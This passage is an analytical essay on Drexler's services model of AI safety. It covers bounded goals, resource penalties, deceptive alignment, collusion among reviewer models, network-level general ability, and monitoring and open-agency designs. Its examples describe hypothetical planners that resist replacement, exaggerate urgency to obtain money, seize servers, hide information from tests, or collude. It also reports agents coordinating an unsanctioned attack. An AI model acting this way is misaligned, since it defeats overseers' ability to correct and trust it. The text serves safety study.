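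"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates what share of three openly available agents' requests to large models could be handled by small ones: 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70% for Cradle, which operates ordinary computer programs. If every request to a large model costs the same and a small model is 20 times cheaper, the total cost would fall by 38%, 57% and 67% respectively. The estimates of 40%, 60% and 70% are judgements based on what each agent does, and the paper didn't test them by replacing the models and measuring the results. Its authors work at NVIDIA, which sells chips for running both large and small models and makes several of the small models the paper recommends.

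Belcak and colleagues address the objection that a large model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. They reply that developers can adapt a small model to the task or let it reason for longer, and that splitting the work makes each request so simple that general understanding matters little. They are less confident about economies of scale, because a provider can keep one large general model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialised model may sit idle for much of the day. They accept that this could cancel the savings from using smaller models and say that "the jury is still out".

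The case for small models is strongest for repetitive work. The paper predicts that large models will remain useful at first in MetaGPT for designing the software's overall structure, adapting plans and finding the causes of errors. It also predicts that small models would struggle in Cradle when a program's windows changed unexpectedly. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as complex multi-step reasoning.

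Price favours using specialised systems for most requests. Unfamiliar requests still need a model that can plan, and the cheapest system capable of handling them is likely to be one that developers have adapted from a general model.

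## What safety remains if the parts do search

Suppose a city's bridge service turns out to contain a general planner, either in its design component or in its coordinator. The hope that services need no general search has then failed for this service, but Drexler's case for safety never relied on that hope. He argues that even a system that searches very hard has little reason to seek power if its goal is limited in time, scope and resources. He adds that a collection of systems with separate goals does not have to behave like one agent.

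### Searching hard for a small goal

The size of a job can matter more than the power of the search. For example, a planner with a job that takes *W* hours on one computer could spend *d* hours getting a second computer and then work twice as fast. This saves time only if *d* + *W*/2 is less than *W*, which means that *W* must be more than 2*d*.

Suppose a planner could spend 20 hours getting a computer that would double its working speed. If its job takes 10 hours, it should just do the job, because the detour alone would take longer. If its job takes 1,000 hours, the detour would let it finish in 520. When a goal has no end point, nearly every such detour is eventually worthwhile. A deadline is therefore protective only if it is short compared with the time it takes to gain power, and a ten-year bridge project leaves plenty of time for that.

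A goal with a short deadline can still reward extreme measures, because a planner can nearly always make success slightly more likely. Say a translation finished by five o'clock is worth 100 points, and the planner has a 99% chance of finishing it in time. Taking over a neighbour's servers as a backup would raise the chance to 99.9%, which adds 0.9 expected points. A planner that counted only these points would take the servers.

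Drexler therefore wants the measure of success to penalise a system for the resources it uses and for its unintended effects on people. In the example, a one-point penalty for taking the servers is enough to make that a bad plan. He argues that stronger optimisation then makes a system safer, because it removes more of whatever the task does not require. During training, developers can also set the penalty for using computing power above its market price. A system trained this way may lack the capacity to devise a harmful plan, since that also takes computation.

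These charges only work for effects that the developers have thought of and can measure. They can easily measure electricity use, but would struggle to measure public trust in the city's engineers. The point about computing power is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2019, because a service adapted from a foundation model can keep abilities that its task does not need.

Clients can also ask for unbounded goals. Drexler describes a reinforcement-learning system with free access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to cause one. Someone could sell this as a service, but it would not be bounded in the sense his argument requires.

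### When training produces a different goal

All of this depends on the system having the goal its developers intended. But training only scores behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A central concern for Hubinger and colleagues was that a learned optimiser might therefore pursue something other than its training objective.

For example, developers might train a planner on thousands of one-day jobs, each of which ends with a construction schedule. Training could produce a planner whose goal is to write today's schedule well, or one whose goal is to have as many bridges built as possible, over any length of time. If writing good schedules is the only way to get bridges built during training, both planners will write good schedules, and developers will not be able to tell them apart by their scores. In use, the second planner might exaggerate a project's urgency to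 obtain money, or try to prevent the city from replacing it with a version that favoured tunnels. A bounded training task limits what developers score, but it does not necessarily limit the goal that the system acquires.

Drexler's point about optimisation partly answers this. Thinking about the next decade's bridges uses computation that doesn't improve today's schedule, so training that penalises computation should favour the planner with the smaller goal. But the difference in computation may be slight, because the planner with the larger goal might only have to work out that good schedules keep it in use. It could then behave exactly as its developers hoped until it had a better option, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

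Rohin Shah thought it reasonable to predict that services trained for bounded tasks would not run broad searches for long-term plans, but he said in 2019 that he would still worry about learned optimisers and did not know what Drexler thought of that worry. Two years later he put the criticism more strongly. Drexler's report separates learning from competence, which might suggest that people would notice a system acquiring a dangerous skill. Shah replied that an AI system would not learn to take over the world by trying and failing. It could make a plan and study the subjects the plan required until it was confident of success, for instance by learning genetics from textbooks if the plan involved a pandemic. He thought this could happen even with standard reinforcement learning, and that the report did not engage with it. Drexler's report could not have answered Hubinger and colleagues' paper,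 which came later and cites it, but the gap in his argument remains.

Drexler came closer to an answer in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, a November 2025 essay now titled *The Resource Frame*. He thinks people expect capable AI to have drives of its own because every intelligence they know evolved. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, whereas training selects models for how well they perform tasks, not for their own survival. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he accepts that models can represent goals, reason about them and act on them, but he regards these as abilities applied to tasks rather than a long-term goal that organises everything a model does. He also concedes that the essay's original title leaves out important qualifiers. He counts deceptive alignment among the real risks, but sees it as a problem for engineering and governance rather than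 an inevitable result of capability.

The comparison with evolution is a good reason not to expect AI systems to have survival as a basic drive. But the standard argument about convergent instrumental goals does not assume such a drive, since it treats survival as a means to some other goal. Drexler agrees that this argument is often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals. The comparison with evolution does not establish how often training produces such systems.

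Selection can also continue after training. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* discusses Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition among companies and armies will subject AI systems to natural selection, giving them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Drexler himself wrote in 2023 that Darwinian pressures tend to produce agent-like behaviour over evolutionary time, and that AI evolution can be fast. For example, a firm that keeps whichever negotiating system wins the most contracts may end up with one that is good at making itself indispensable.

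A different objection, made in the November 2023 forum post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, is that skill at long tasks tends to go with having wants. One reply there is that a person can devise a plan to destroy the world without wanting to carry it out. The response to this is that the original question was whether a system could do such a thing without wanting anything at all, not just without wanting one particular thing. For example, a novelist can plot a murder without wanting anyone dead, but still wants to finish the book.

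The objection matters little for a translator that finishes in seconds. It is more serious for a coordinator that must keep steering a project towards some result through ten years of setbacks. But that result could be a single finished bridge, so even if long tasks and wants are linked, the wants need not be unbounded.

### Whether separate goals add up to one

Even if every service has the intended goal, the collection might behave like a single agent. Drexler reports that many people assume any set of rational AI systems must do so. He begins his reply with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Even a program that never acts meets these conditions, as does one that acts only once, because neither can contradict itself. A highly capable translation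 system can therefore be rational in this sense without having any preferences about what happens after it finishes translating.

Groups of rational members can fail the same conditions. Suppose three services review designs A, B and C for a bridge.

| Reviewer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Appearance | C | A | B |

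In a majority vote among the three reviewers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No utility function can produce that cycle, so the group is not maximising anything, even though each reviewer is consistent. Drexler also points out that a client can choose between competing services, and that treating them as a single agent assumes away that choice.

This proves only that a group need not be an agent. Drexler warns that linked services could still develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He sees no clear line between agents and non-agents, and notes that evolution has produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems. He says the conditions for avoiding such behaviour need further study, both by people who design stable and transparent systems and by those who study how agents behave.

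Feedback among services could give the whole system a long-term goal. A budgeting service might give money to whichever project reports the most progress. A reporting service might learn which reports bring in money, and a hiring service might enlarge whichever project can pay. Each job ends within an hour, but together they could keep one project growing for years. A long-term goal can also be stored in a shared plan, as with Shah's plan maker and plan executor.

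Drexler expects something similar on a larger scale. Useful services tend to stay in operation, and those that provide value acquire resources, though some may acquire them by theft or fraud. Competition also improves the technology. The whole system therefore drifts towards several of the aims on Bostrom's list without any service planning it. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and says that treating them as a will is like attributing a will to an economy. The distinction is useful because a tropism does not involve a central planner that deceives its overseers. But a system without a will can still do harm, just as fishing fleets can empty a sea without anyone intending it.

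### General ability in a network

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take Drexler's model as a precedent and focus on its dangers. They propose that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses trends by running code, and an orchestrator combines the results into a financial report that none of them could have produced alone.

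Most safety methods deal with one system at a time, so people might not recognise general ability that arose from a network of systems. It could build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduced an orchestrator that was better at distributing tasks. Drexler recommends that people set the objectives and machines do the bounded jobs, but the network might set the objectives itself and hire people for narrow or physical jobs.

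Tomašev and colleagues also draw on philosophical work about corporations to argue that a group can have motives different from those of its members. Philosophers in this tradition count something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. A company can meet these conditions through its accounts, strategy and staff, even if no employee personally cares about its growth target. A network of services with a shared database and a standing plan might meet them too.

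They propose governing the network as well as each agent. Agents would trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and people would check outputs before they took effect outside it. Safety measures for individual agents, monitoring and regulation would add further protection. The monitors would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents could complete, and look for stable clusters of agents that exchanged a lot of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the same hypothesis and identifies a gap between verifying the safety of each agent and assuring the safety of the system they form.

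Tomašev and colleagues describe a future network, and connecting agents does not always make them more capable. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents often did worse than a single agent with the same budget. A patchwork of agents is most plausible when a strong coordinator can divide new problems well, but general search is also hardest to avoid in that case.

### What people can see and limit

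A visible structure helps whether or not the components search. If the bridge planner has to hand its plan to separate services, people and other programs can read the plan before it is carried out. In a single agent, the plan might never leave the network in a readable form.

Developers can also limit what each part knows. Drexler notes that a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, whatever code it uses to communicate. A planner that has never received the city's bank passwords cannot put them in a plan. Inference can fill some gaps, but no one could work out the text of an encyclopedia article from knowledge of physics alone.

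He also suggests giving a component access to an efficient outside tool during training. Training is then less likely to develop the same ability inside the component, and people can see when it uses the tool. Monitors could also track which services a system calls. Requests about food preparation and delivery would be normal from a system that organises food production, but repeated requests about poisons would need an explanation.

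When components exchange numerical codes, Drexler proposes training another network to extract a specific kind of information from them. If it can recover an image from a code, the code must contain the image. He limits this to codes that are not deliberately obscure. A general searcher with its own goal is the component most likely to hide information, so the test may fail on the component that most needs testing.

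Shah objected that closer integration makes a system more opaque, and he expected it to make malicious behaviour harder to notice too. His objection applies to all of these safeguards. For example, developers might withhold the city's budget from the survey model but train it jointly with a structural model that has the budget. If the two models exchange thousands of unlabelled numbers, the restriction does little to keep budget information from the survey model.

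Foundation models weaken the limits on information in another way, because their parameters already contain broad knowledge. Operators can't withhold chemistry from a model trained on chemistry textbooks, though they can still withhold the city's passwords.

### Whether the reviewers would collude

People may not be able to judge a long plan even when they can read it, so they will want AI systems to review it. This safeguard fails if the reviewers collude with the planner. Drexler assumes that the individual systems are extremely capable and may be deceptive, and argues that developers can still make collusion fragile by using several systems to propose answers and different ones to criticise them. The table compares his conditions with a system in which every part is a copy of the same foundation model.

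| Condition that hinders collusion | Whether copies of one model meet it |
|---|---|
| There are many participants | Yes, though the number adds little protection if all of them choose alike |
| One defector can ruin the scheme | Only if at least one copy would defect |
| Participants have different histories and objectives | Not by default, though separate training and instructions add some variety |
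| Each decides once, and cannot see most of the others' actions | Yes, if the copies have no memory or shared channel |
| They lack common knowledge of their situation | Partly, because each copy may be able to predict the others without any messages |

Some of these conditions depend on how developers set up the system rather than which model they use. Drexler observed in 2023 that developers can vary models through training and prompts, and that persistent memory and communication between models are optional. But many useful systems have both, because agents on a long project have to save their progress and share results.

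Copies can also fail together without colluding. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a dangerous plan 10% of the time. All three will miss it once in 1,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they are copies that always miss the same plans. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say that layers of defence are robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. They also list a shared base model among the advantages that AI groups have over human ones, because it can reduce conflict within the group. However, a shared base model would be a weakness in a panel of reviewers, whose mistakes should be as independent as possible.

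Drexler considers a worst case in which nearly isolated superintelligent systems deduce that others like them exist and decide to collude. He replies that they would also deduce that there are systems unlike them, including judges and competitors, and would see that joint deception was risky. That reply is convincing only if those different systems are there. Developers who want this protection would have to use models with different training and pay to maintain more than one.

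According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), several hundred OpenAI agents that were being tested joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated it on a shared message board. Giving agents separate jobs is therefore not enough to prevent them from working together if they can find a way to communicate.

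### Separating goals, planning and action

By 2023 Drexler was using "open agency" to mean an organisation of AI systems and people that can do what an agent does while keeping the agent's functions separate. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares it with a human institution that can send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands everything about the mission and no single agent controls it. Drexler claims that trust can come from the structure, so that no component has to be fully reliable. He also says that an open agency avoids the problem of an agent that resists correction, because its plans include ways to revise them.

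That claim depends on who controls the revisions. If people can discard a plan and get another from a different planner, they can correct the organisation even when one planner has a bad goal. If the same model drafts the plan, reviews it and reports on the results, the separate roles offer much less protection.

In 2024, researchers influenced by Drexler described the possible separations in more detail, dividing agency into goals, the ability to act, awareness of the situation, and the ability to plan. A person normally has all four, but they can be split between people. When a client asks a consultant for a strategy, the client supplies the goal and carries out the plan, while the consultant supplies the planning and perhaps much of the knowledge of the situation. A doctor treating a patient in a coma plans and acts but tries to follow the patient's wishes. AI could allow finer divisions,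 with a written goal and separate systems to describe the situation, plan, and act.

A general planner in this arrangement could plan for goals it does not have. People do this when they imagine how a burglar would enter their house so they can improve the locks. The researchers were unsure whether anyone could build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it a goal of its own, and noted that a developer might add one on purpose. They distinguished these ulterior motives from simple biases, like those of an adviser who never suggests breaking the law, which seem unlikely to lead to the pursuit of power. They were describing what was possible and made no strong claims about how easy or useful these systems would be to build.

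The bridge planner that secretly favours more bridges has an ulterior motive. If it can only write plans, the motive has to show up in its recommendations, such as an unnecessary second crossing or a budget that leaves nothing for tunnels. The city can ask an independently trained planner for an alternative and look into the differences. If the first planner also controls the money and the contractors, it can start building the second crossing before anyone has compared the plans.
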